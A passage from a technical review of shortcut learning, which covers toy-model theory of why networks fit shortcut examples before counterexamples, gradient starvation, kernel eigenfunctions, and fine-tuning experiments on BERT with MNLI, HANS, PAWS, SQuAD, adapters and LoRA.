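The loss on the shortcut-free example never rises, because v has no effect on it. In a study whose slower group consists of shortcut-free examples, like Du and colleagues', that group's loss can therefore fall later than the other group's without ever rising, even if the model relies heavily on the shortcut.

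A model that used only the shortcut would minimise its average loss by giving a probability of 0.95 to the label the shortcut predicts. Its loss would then be 0.05 on shortcut examples and 3.00 on counterexamples. The counterexample loss in the table peaks at only 1.59 because the model was learning the task coordinate at the same time.

### How long the shortcut lasts

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same kind of data. With unlimited training, a linear model converges to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. On the two-coordinate data, this classifier ignores the shortcut. But the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the task coordinate's, may shrink only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.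 At that rate, training for 10,000 steps instead of 100 would only halve it. Convergence is slower when shortcut examples are more common.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether frequency alone has this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They repeated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so the task coordinate stays just as informative. Networks trained on the unequal mixture still relied more on the cue than networks trained on an equal mixture, for both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

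Real inputs contain more than the task feature and one shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added 298 coordinates of random noise to the two-coordinate model and trained it on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and p = 0.9. The training loss on counterexamples again fell late and approached zero, but the model classified only about 30% of new counterexamples correctly. It had used the noise to fit the training counterexamples and still relied on the shortcut. The training loss on counterexamples can therefore fall even if the model never learns to rely more on the task feature than on the shortcut.

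### Gradient starvation

The shortcut also slows learning of the task coordinate. If we remove the shortcut coordinate from the two-weight model, u reaches 2.26 after 10 steps instead of 1.28, and the loss on every example is 0.099. With the shortcut, the loss on counterexamples is still 1.215 after 10 steps.

A well-fitted example has a small gradient. The shortcut examples contribute 0.475 to the change in u at the start, but only 0.065 after two updates, because the model already gets them right with high confidence. These examples also contain the task coordinate, but using it would reduce their loss very little.

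Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied data in which every example of a class has one feature and only some have a second, and found that the more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They break down what a network can learn into separate features, each with a strength, and measure how strongly the trained network responds to each. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

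d(final response to feature 2) / d(strength of feature 1)² < 0

They prove that this happens when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the same examples contain both, so that learning one affects the gradient for the other. The proof covers two classes and two features, and it assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights throughout training.

Their demonstration uses two curved classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. After a small shift that lets a straight line separate the classes, the network uses only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout and a change of optimiser do not make the network use the vertical axis, but a penalty on large outputs does. This supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from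 reducing the loss by becoming ever more confident based on the horizontal axis alone.

The main limitation for split loss curves is that the definition concerns the end of training, not the order of events. The demonstration also has no counterexamples, so one feature can bring the whole loss close to zero. Counterexamples keep a high loss until the model learns something else about them, so in the two-weight model the starvation is only partial and u keeps growing.

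### Harmful and harmless cues in image networks

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, saw the same rise and fall in image classifiers. In one of their datasets, Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 usually appears in its own colour. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on shortcut examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose before it began to fall. Nam and colleagues built a debiasing method on this difference.

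They then used the same images but made colour the label and the digit the cue. The two curves were now almost indistinguishable. The final accuracies show the same asymmetry. The test images combine every digit with every colour equally often, and the last column gives results for networks trained on similarly balanced data.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Accuracy after biased training (%) | Accuracy after unbiased training (%) |
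|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of corruption | object | 98.34 | 99.62 |

The correlation between digit and colour is equally strong in both directions, so the correlation alone can't explain the difference. Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue is harmful ("malignant") only if it is easier to learn than the task, and is otherwise harmless ("benign"). In the two-weight model, B corresponds to how easy the cue is to learn. With B = 0.5 instead of 2, the loss after the first step is 0.43 on shortcut examples and 0.52 on counterexamples, down from 0.69 for both.

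The share of shortcut examples still matters when the cue is the easier feature. As this share rose from 95% to 99.5% in the digit task, accuracy on the balanced test images fell from 77.6% to 35.3%.

Nam and colleagues infer which attribute is easier from the result they want to explain, which is a weakness of this account. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) provides a measure that does not depend on training. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, colour accounts for 25.4% of the variance in the pixels, and whether the digit is below 5 accounts for 16.6%. This fits the observed order of learning, colour before digit. Pixel variance is unlikely to be as useful for text, where a single word such as "not" can reverse the label.

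### Shortcuts as leading directions of the kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* offers a more general way to define ease. It is a table with an entry for every pair of training examples, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the model's output on the other. In a very wide network, the table hardly changes during training. It can then be broken down into separate patterns, or eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the error that remains in a pattern after time t is

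remaining error = starting error × e^(−ηλt)

For the two-weight model with B = 2 and p = 0.95, the eigenvalues are 4.84 and 0.157, so the network learns the first pattern about 31 times as fast as the second. Each pattern is a weighted mixture of the two coordinates.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Weight on the task coordinate | Weight on the shortcut coordinate | Margin on shortcut examples | Margin on counterexamples |
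|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 2.24 | −1.39 |
| Slow | 0.157 | 0.91 | −0.42 | 0.06 | 1.75 |

The fast pattern gives shortcut examples a large positive margin and counterexamples a negative one, which creates the early gap in loss between the two groups. The slow pattern has almost no effect on shortcut examples, but it corrects the counterexamples, so their loss falls later.

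*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves a version of this for clustered data, assuming a linear network and a normal distribution within each cluster. The feature that points towards a cluster's centre has a larger eigenvalue when the cluster contains more examples or its centre is farther from the origin. So if the centres are about equally far from the origin, a cue shared by most of the training set belongs to a pattern the network learns quickly.

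Lim and colleagues also find that features of larger clusters have more influence after training has converged, provided that the examples vary within each cluster. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the lasting reliance on shortcuts to cross-entropy training's tendency to maximise the smallest margin, and they propose losses that encourage equal margins. Lim and colleagues show that with a very strong penalty on large outputs, which is one way to control the margins, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would give. That boundary can still favour the shortcut. Maximising the margin may therefore contribute to the problem, but it isn't the only cause.

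To test the theory outside linear networks, Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of birds and of celebrities. The shortcut labels matched the leading patterns of the network's kernel better than the true labels did. However, they chose the shortcut labels from the network's predictions on test images, which partly explains the better match. A stronger test would fix the shortcut labels in advance and use the kernel to predict which ones the network will learn.

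### When the task needs a combination of features

The two features in the two-weight model are equally simple and differ only in size, but many real shortcuts, such as word overlap, are also simpler in kind than the task. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates are equal (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It agrees with the label except in the counterexamples, whose share of the examples is now written λ.

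They train both layers of a two-layer network on the logistic loss with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), drawing new examples for every batch. The proof divides training into phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes the neuron support the shortcut's prediction.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar relative rate, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction almost always follows the shortcut.
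3. For most of training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly because the loss on the shortcut examples is already small. The small loss also suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on shortcut examples and 0% on counterexamples after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. This effect is stronger than gradient starvation in the two-weight model, where the counterexamples recover within 22 steps.

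The difference comes partly from the theorem's assumption that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as d increases. The theorem therefore covers the early gap but not the later fall in the loss on counterexamples. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 coordinates, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500 when counterexamples were common enough, while other neurons kept the shortcut.

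The simplified calculation follows a single neuron that has already learned the shortcut and gives the time at which its XOR weight overtakes its shortcut weight:

crossing time = ln(√g / starting XOR weight) / [2λ(1 − λ)g], where g = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Time is measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the crossing time is 12.6 when 10% of the examples are counterexamples and 59.0, or 4.7 times as long, when 1% are. The formula ignores how the growing XOR weight changes the loss and does not describe a whole network, so it is better evidence that rarer counterexamples delay the crossing than of how long the delay is.

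The separate groups of neurons suggest that late learning adds the task rule without erasing the shortcut. In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) report something similar for ordinary image networks, which learn the intended correlations later in training. They removed some of the weights, left the others unchanged, and extracted a smaller network that solved the task without the biased feature.

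### Batch size

Li and colleagues' theory assumes that a network contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the task. It treats training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies, helping to train one subnetwork or the other. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads among the examples, while a few switch at random.

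Under the theory's conditions, every example ends up training the shortcut subnetwork in full-batch gradient descent, but the task subnetwork in SGD with small batches. The outcomes differ because of what the batches contain. If 1% of examples follow the task strategy, they make up 1% of every full-batch update, but a single one makes up at least 10% of the update from a batch of 10. Its loss therefore falls more, and its strategy is more likely to spread.

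Li and colleagues compared full-batch training with training in batches of 128 on their two-class Colored MNIST, and both brought the training loss to zero. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, while with small batches they separated by digit. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. But colour and label were correlated in the test data just as in the training data, so this difference is little evidence of how much each model relied on the shortcut. Small batches also give many more updates per epoch, which could produce a similar result if both methods ran for the same number of epochs.

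LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut, but their proof requires batches so large that each one closely matches the average over all possible data. That setting is closer to Li and colleagues' full-batch case, so the proof doesn't necessarily contradict this theory. Neither result establishes what happens in fine-tuning on MNLI with batches of 32, where Lee and colleagues' counterexamples are so rare that most batches contain none. The theory of the game doesn't include this imbalance.

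### Starting from pre-trained features

In fine-tuning, as in all these models, common examples dominate the early updates, and their gradients shrink once the model fits them. A new output layer also starts with weights close to zero, like the two-weight model, and gives every label a similar probability. The main difference is that pre-training has already determined how easily each feature can be read from the model's internal representation of the input.

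The two-weight model can include this by making the task coordinate equal to Cy instead of y. The loss on counterexamples then rises at first only if

B²(2p − 1) > C²

With B = 2, p = 0.95 and C = 2, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 4, so there is no rise. After one step, the loss is 0.02 on shortcut examples and 0.60 on counterexamples. The model already classifies both groups correctly, although the shortcut weight is still 0.9. In fine-tuning, the lack of a rise is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut.

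Experiments with language models support the idea that both quantities matter. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pre-training and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. These correspond roughly to the sizes of the coordinates and to p.

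*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compares versions of RoBERTa with different amounts of pre-training text. It reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs across 13 models, on tasks where a surface feature and a grammatical one could both explain the labels. Models learned to represent both kinds of feature with relatively little pre-training data, but began to prefer the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. The preference varied considerably between pairs of features. A model can therefore represent a task feature and still rely on the shortcut.

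If a researcher trains only the output layer, B and C stay fixed, and the two-weight model applies almost literally. If all the weights can change, the features change too, and the shortcut examples can make the shortcut easier to read. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies both cases in a simple linear network. Depending on the scale of the starting weights, the network may reuse its pre-trained features as they are, reuse and refine them, or depend very little on pre-training. The theory describes the solution at the end of training and does not include a shortcut, so it does not predict which of two groups of examples the network fits first.

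It is also unclear whether shortcuts are "leading" directions in fine-tuned language models. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the total change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights into components ordered by size, then deleted the smallest ones. Across three language models and four classification datasets, this reduced reliance on shortcuts while preserving accuracy on the task. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the gap between groups shrank by a factor of up to five, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The shortcut therefore seems to lie among the smaller components of the change.

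This doesn't necessarily conflict with the kernel theory, which ranks patterns by how fast a model learns them, not by how far its weights move. A feature that is already easy to read needs only a small change in the weights to have a large effect. After 22 steps in the two-weight model, the shortcut weight is about half the task weight, but the two features contribute almost equally to the score.

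## What fine-tuning experiments found about the order of learning

Most experiments on the order of learning date from 2020 to 2022 and use BERT or models of similar size. Fine-tuned models consistently picked up shortcuts early in these experiments, but only some of the experiments measured training loss. Others measured accuracy or F1, a question-answering score that gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one. More recent work often doesn't cover when models learn shortcuts. For example, Sun and Troitskii show that fine-tuning still introduces shortcuts in three instruction-tuned language models, but they don't show when this happens during training.

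The experiments also differ in how well they separate the effect of the shortcut from general difficulty. Examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer may be harder to learn for other reasons, such as longer sentences or ambiguous labels. This is difficult to rule out when comparing groups of examples from existing data, but much easier when comparing two versions of the same example.

### Slow fitting of counterexamples in MNLI

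In 2020, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 20 epochs. They plotted the average loss on all training examples and, separately, on the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap. The loss on these counterexamples fell more slowly than the average and took more than 15 epochs, or about 184,000 updates, to get close to zero.

Accuracy on held-out MNLI data showed a similar delay, levelling off around epoch 5 across all examples and around epoch 10 for the counterexamples. Accuracy on HANS also kept rising until about epoch 10. The model had not trained on these test pairs, so until then it was learning something that carried over to new counterexamples. The training loss on counterexamples then fell for at least five more epochs without a matching gain in held-out accuracy, which may reflect growing confidence or memorisation.

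Shortcut examples make up only a small part of the average that Tu and colleagues compared with counterexamples. Their curves therefore show that BERT fits counterexamples more slowly than the average example, but not that it fits shortcut examples faster. In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared shortcut examples with counterexamples directly, using the MNLI pairs with complete overlap. When they trained all of BERT's weights, the model fitted the shortcut examples first and the counterexamples soon afterwards. Its accuracy on HANS improved once it had fitted the shortcut examples. These results confirm the order, although the gap between the two groups may partly reflect how fast the model learns the label "entailment".

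### Deleting the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues also tested whether the slowly fitted examples matter for HANS. They deleted increasing numbers of non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and fine-tuned models on the remaining data. Accuracy on HANS fell as they deleted more pairs. With 6.4% deleted, most of the pre-trained models scored near chance, no better than models without pre-training. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen examples did not lower accuracy.

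These models therefore don't learn from pre-training alone that the overlap rule can fail. They need training examples that contradict it, and the loss on those examples falls late. This helps explain why accuracy on HANS can keep improving after accuracy on ordinary MNLI data has levelled off.

The test shows less clearly which counterexamples matter. The deleted 6.4% amounts to more than 16,000 pairs, whether it is a share of the whole training set or only of the non-entailment pairs. Tu and colleagues counted only 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. Most of the deleted pairs therefore had less overlap, and BERT usually gets such pairs right. The deletions also made "entailment" slightly more common in the remaining data, which random deletion does not do. Deleting the same number of non-entailment pairs with low overlap would have been a closer control.

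A smaller test on Quora Question Pairs avoids most of these problems. The shortcut is to treat two questions as paraphrases if they contain the same words. The matching challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora data together with several related datasets, then repeated the training without the 228 non-paraphrases that had complete word overlap.

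| Examples deleted from the Quora data | Accuracy on held-out Quora pairs (%) | Accuracy on PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| 228 random examples | 91.3 | 44.3 |
| 228 counterexamples | 91.3 | 38.2 |

The 228 counterexamples are only 0.06% of the Quora training set, too few to visibly affect the average loss or change the balance of labels. Deleting them still lowered the PAWS score by 7.7 points, while deleting random examples lowered it by 1.6.

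### General difficulty

Loss also falls at different speeds for reasons unrelated to a known shortcut. Steele (2026) measured how much the 100 people who labelled each entailment pair in a collection disagreed about it. Steele then fine-tuned models and calculated the area under each example's loss curve, which is large if the loss stays high for a long time. Disagreement correlated positively with this area in all 25 conditions, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.43, so ambiguity explains part of the order in which models fit examples, but far from all of it. If counterexamples are more ambiguous than shortcut examples, their loss would fall later even in a model that ignored the shortcut.

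Tu and colleagues partly tested how hard the counterexamples are by fine-tuning models directly on 11,990 examples from HANS, where word overlap does not predict the label. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy, so sentences like those in HANS are easy for a pre-trained model to learn when the shortcut doesn't help. With the same number of PAWS examples, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar.

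This suggests that difficulty is more likely to explain slow learning on the Quora counterexamples than on those in MNLI. But HANS comes from a small number of templates, and the counterexamples in MNLI are more varied, so fast learning on HANS doesn't prove that the MNLI counterexamples would be equally easy without the shortcut.

General difficulty is a bigger problem for studies that infer a shortcut from loss without dividing the examples. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) plotted the minimum, quartiles and maximum of the losses in each batch during the first 15,000 steps of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI. The lowest quarter of the losses soon fell below 0.1, while most of the others were still high. They suggest that shortcuts may be the reason, but any dataset with a mixture of easy and hard examples could produce the same spread.

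Utama and colleagues also trained a model with less weight on examples that a briefly trained auxiliary model had confidently got right. The main model's losses were less spread out, and its median loss fell more slowly. Down-weighting should have these effects whether those examples were easy because of a shortcut or for some other reason.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, rely on even less detailed curves. In the first epoch, overall loss fell faster with ordinary fine-tuning than with their debiasing method. They attributed this to the model learning shortcuts early. Their method adds a penalty when masking influential words changes the model's predictions. This penalty could slow training regardless of which examples the model learns first, so the result is weak evidence about the order of learning.

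### Changing the order of the data

Du and colleagues divided the examples into a biased group and a shortcut-free group, and varied when each group appeared in training. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and Baidu's ERNIE on LCQMC, and plotted the loss for three orders of presentation.

When each epoch began with the biased examples, the loss fell faster than with a random order. It rose slightly when the shortcut-free examples began, then fell again. When the shortcut-free examples came first, the loss fell more slowly than with a random order until the biased examples began, and then more quickly. All three models showed this pattern.

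The markers in the plots show when the model had seen every example in a group once during that epoch, although the captions describe them as the times when the model finished "learning" each group. With batches of 64, a model that sees the 98,260 biased examples first reaches the last one at step 1,536. The 140,506 shortcut-free examples take another 2,195 steps, and the epoch ends at step 3,731. If the shortcut-free examples come first, the model reaches the last of them at step 2,196. These numbers depend only on the sizes of the groups and batches and would be the same for a model that learned nothing, so they don't show when the model fit each group.

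The most useful comparison is between the first 1,536 steps of the two sorted runs. Each run starts from the same pre-trained model and trains on a single group, and the loss falls faster on the biased examples. In the first epoch, every batch contains examples the model has not yet trained on, so a falling loss means the model has learned something that helps with other examples in the group.

It is less clear that the link between biased words and labels causes the rapid fall in loss on biased examples. A word can count as biased even if it occurs in only three examples, and in the first epoch the model sees at most two of them before it reaches the third. Such a word can hardly explain the rapid fall. More frequent biased words could explain it, but so could any other property that makes the biased examples easier. A control experiment could compare them with shortcut-free examples of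 similar length, word frequency and label balance.

Du and colleagues have separate evidence that the trained models use the biased words. They applied LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. On LCQMC's test data, biased words ranked among the four most influential words about 80% of the time, well above the rate for randomly chosen words. This supports the claim that the words act as shortcuts, but it doesn't show when the models learned to use them.

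### Two versions of the same question

A better way to control for difficulty is to make an easy and a hard version of each example. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* for reading comprehension, in which a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. They built two sets of paired questions from SQuAD, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

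- **Question-word matching.** A model can answer a "who" question without understanding it if the passage names only one person. In the hard version, the passage names other people too. To make the easy version, Lai and colleagues deleted the sentences that named them.
- **Simple matching.** A model can often find the answer in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The easy version of the passage contains such a sentence as well as a paraphrase of it, and the hard version contains only the paraphrase.

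The hard versions are shortcut-free examples rather than counterexamples, because the shortcut doesn't lead to a particular wrong answer. Lai and colleagues made the paraphrases by machine-translating the English text into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They checked 80 questions by hand and found that 76 had an answer. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 easy questions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard ones required the model to recognise a paraphrase.

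Lai and colleagues first trained BERT separately on the easy and hard versions of 1,000 questions. With question-word matching, F1 on the training questions reached 90% after 250 steps for the easy version and 350 for the hard one. With batches of six, that is about 1.5 passes through the easy questions and 2.1 through the hard ones. The easy version also required less of the model's capacity. When they blocked part of BERT's final layer, 96 of its units were enough for an F1 of 91% on the easy questions, but the hard ones required 384.

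These runs measure how easy each version is to learn, but not what happens when the two compete, so Lai and colleagues also trained models on mixtures and tracked F1 on test questions of both kinds. They used BERT and BiDAF, an older network without BERT's pre-training. In every mixture, even when only 10% of the training questions had a shortcut, the score on easy questions rose much faster during the first few epochs.

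Whether the gap later narrowed depended on the share of questions with a shortcut. With BiDAF and question-word matching, the F1 gap between easy and hard questions peaked at 27 points when 10% of the questions had a shortcut, and then narrowed to 24. When 90% had one, the score on easy questions stayed at about 85% for the next 800 steps and the score on hard questions hardly changed. BERT also kept a large gap late in training when 90% of the questions had a shortcut.

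Passages that name fewer people leave fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the early gap is not entirely due to a learned shortcut. Both models did much better on the easy versions even after training only on hard ones. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to guess among the names that fit the question word, which is always right when the passage contains only one such name.

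To prevent this, they built another dataset and removed the competing names from both versions of the passage. In the hard version, they also replaced names with random people, times or places, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". In the easy version, they replaced each name with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. After training only on hard questions, both models scored about equally well on the two versions. The gap returned when the training data included easy questions, and it grew with their share.

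This is the strongest evidence in the study that the shortcut itself creates a gap. The two versions are about equally hard for a model that has no reason to learn the shortcut, so a general difference in difficulty can't explain why the gap grows. However, this gap is in F1 on test questions, and a gap in training loss could be a different size.

### A cue that gives away the label

Utama and colleagues separated the shortcut from the task even more directly. They added a number to the start of the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs, using 0 for "contradiction", 1 for "entailment" and 2 for "neutral". In separate runs, the number matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these pairs. During training, they tested BERT on MNLI pairs with the correct number, with a wrong number and with no number. The sentences are equally hard whether the number is right or wrong, so a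 difference in accuracy must come from the number.

Within the first 10,000 steps, accuracy approached 100% on pairs with the correct number and 0% on pairs with a wrong one. The pattern was clearest when the number was right 90% of the time, but it appeared in all four runs. Even when the number was right only 60% of the time, the model relied on it early in training, although it could eventually get about 84% of pairs right by reading the sentences. It apparently learned the less accurate rule first because that rule was easier.

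In the two-weight model, even a fairly unreliable cue can dominate early in training. If the cue is right 60% of the time, the loss on counterexamples rises at first when the shortcut coordinate is more than about 2.2 times the size of the task coordinate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a similar condition. Both conditions are only a rough guide to Utama and colleagues' experiment, which has three labels and adds the cue to only some of the examples.

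The model later corrected many of its mistakes. By the end of training, its accuracy was as follows:

| Share of numbers that were right in training (%) | Accuracy without a number (%) | Accuracy with the correct number (%) | Accuracy with a wrong number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |
| 80 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 70 | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 60 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |

Accuracy on the original pairs is almost the same in every row, so an ordinary test would not show how much the models differ. In the first row, changing only the number lowers accuracy by 35 points. This model has learned to do the task when there is no number, but its answers still often follow the number when there is one.

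The recovery may be faster in this experiment than with natural shortcuts because the counterexamples are so common. When 90% of the numbers are right, almost 12,000 training pairs still have a wrong number. By McCoy and colleagues' count, the overlap rule in MNLI is right about as often but has only about one forty-fifth as many counterexamples. A number that names the label is also much easier to detect than word overlap, which requires the model to compare two sentences. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the order of learning, but not for how long the delay would last with a natural shortcut.

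The gap in loss can also be much smaller than the gap in accuracy suggests. After one pass through 5,000 of the training examples, Utama and colleagues' model gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 0.4. If a model gives 0.4 to the label that the number indicates and 0.3 to each of the other two, its loss is 0.92 when the number is right and 1.20 when it is wrong, compared with 1.10 for an even guess. The losses differ by less than 0.3, even though accuracy is 100% when the number is right and 0% when it is wrong.

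### The order among several shortcuts

Real datasets often contain more than one shortcut, and models don't learn them all at the same speed. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where several shortcuts worked equally well. During training, they tested the models on separate sets of questions, with only one of the shortcuts working in each set. A higher score on one set suggests that the model relies more on that set's shortcut.

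For questions whose answer is a piece of the passage, one study compared three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, and choosing the only name or date of the right type. F1 was highest throughout training on questions whose answer was in the first sentence, and it rose sharply there within the first several hundred steps for both models tested, on both datasets. The models also did better when either of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

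On multiple-choice questions, the order of two shortcuts reversed during training. One shortcut was to choose the answer that shared the most words with the passage and question. The other was to choose an answer containing the word most strongly associated with correct answers, which was "and" in RACE, a dataset of English exam questions. Early in training, models were more accurate on the questions that the overlap shortcut solved, but by the end they were more accurate on those that the single-word shortcut solved.

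Shinoda and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may be able to detect overlap from the start because their attention mechanism compares words with one another. The link between the word "and" and correct answers is specific to the dataset, so a model may need hundreds of steps to learn it.

The researchers also compared the shortcuts using a measure based on loss. For each shortcut, they took questions that only this shortcut solves, trained a model from scratch on a small portion of them and measured its loss on the next portion. They repeated this with more and more data and added up the losses. The total, called the description length, is low if a model needs few examples to predict the rest well. On 3,000 RACE questions, BERT's total was about 520 bits for the single-word shortcut and 4,160 bits for the overlap shortcut, or 0.17 and 1.39 bits per question. Guessing among four answers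 would take 2 bits per question.

The single word was much easier to learn overall, even though the model learned overlap faster at first. A split loss curve that covers only the first few hundred steps could therefore be misleading about which shortcut the model will end up using. A late fall in loss could also come from the model learning a second shortcut, such as the negation cue in MNLI, rather than the task.

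Shinoda and colleagues' training sets contain no counterexamples, so their experiment can't show whether models learn a shortcut before the task. The questions also differ between their test sets and may not be equally difficult. A difference in difficulty doesn't as easily explain the change in order on the multiple-choice questions, because each test set stays the same throughout training.

### When the shortcut appears

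A model that learns a shortcut before the task may still not learn it from the first step. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on 25 to 16,000 MNLI pairs, for five epochs each time. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal representation of a pair. They took worse probe performance on HANS than on MNLI as a sign that the model had adopted the shortcut.

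Before fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy was 59% on MNLI and 61% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 25 or 100 pairs, accuracy on HANS was 67–68%, still slightly higher than on MNLI. Between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs, accuracy on HANS fell sharply while accuracy on MNLI rose. With 16,000 pairs, the probe scored 86% on MNLI and 72% on HANS. When Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used 8,000 pairs from each dataset, the scores were 83% and 85%, so the gap depended on the training data, not just the number of examples.

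With a batch size of eight and five passes through the data, 1,000 pairs correspond to 625 updates and 8,000 pairs to 5,000 updates. Training on all of MNLI would take about ten times as many updates per epoch as the 8,000-pair run took in total. The shortcut therefore seems to emerge after a short initial period, but within what would be the first epoch on the full dataset.

The exact timing is uncertain because each dataset size required a separate run, and the learning rate and number of epochs may also affect it. The sharp fall on HANS surprised Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, who found it was smaller in the model's last layer than in the one before it. A probe also measures how easily a classifier can extract the label from the model, not what the model itself predicts. A low loss on shortcut examples after a few dozen updates could therefore have another cause, such as an early bias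 toward one label.

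## How the timing differs between models and tuning methods

Most experiments on the order of learning trained all of a model's weights. Many people now use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the pre-trained ones unchanged. This saves memory but also seems to make models fit counterexamples later. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared loss curves for full fine-tuning and two parameter-efficient methods.

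### Adapters and LoRA on BERT

An *adapter* is a small network that sits between a model's existing layers. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, it compresses the 768 numbers that BERT computes for each token to 48 and then expands them again. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) adds a correction to an existing weight matrix W:

new matrix = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are narrow matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. Training changes only A and B. At rank 16, the correction to a 768 × 768 matrix has 24,576 trainable weights, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself.

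Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and FEVER with different numbers of trainable weights. The loss on shortcut examples fell quickly every time, but the loss on counterexamples fell more slowly the fewer weights they trained. With full fine-tuning, the loss on counterexamples fell soon after the loss on shortcut examples.

They also tested the models on three challenge sets: HANS for MNLI, FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER and PAWS for Quora Question Pairs.

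| Method | Weights trained (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 84.6 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 33.4 |
| Adapter | 0.81 | 82.6 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 34.5 |
| LoRA | 0.53 | 83.6 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 34.1 |

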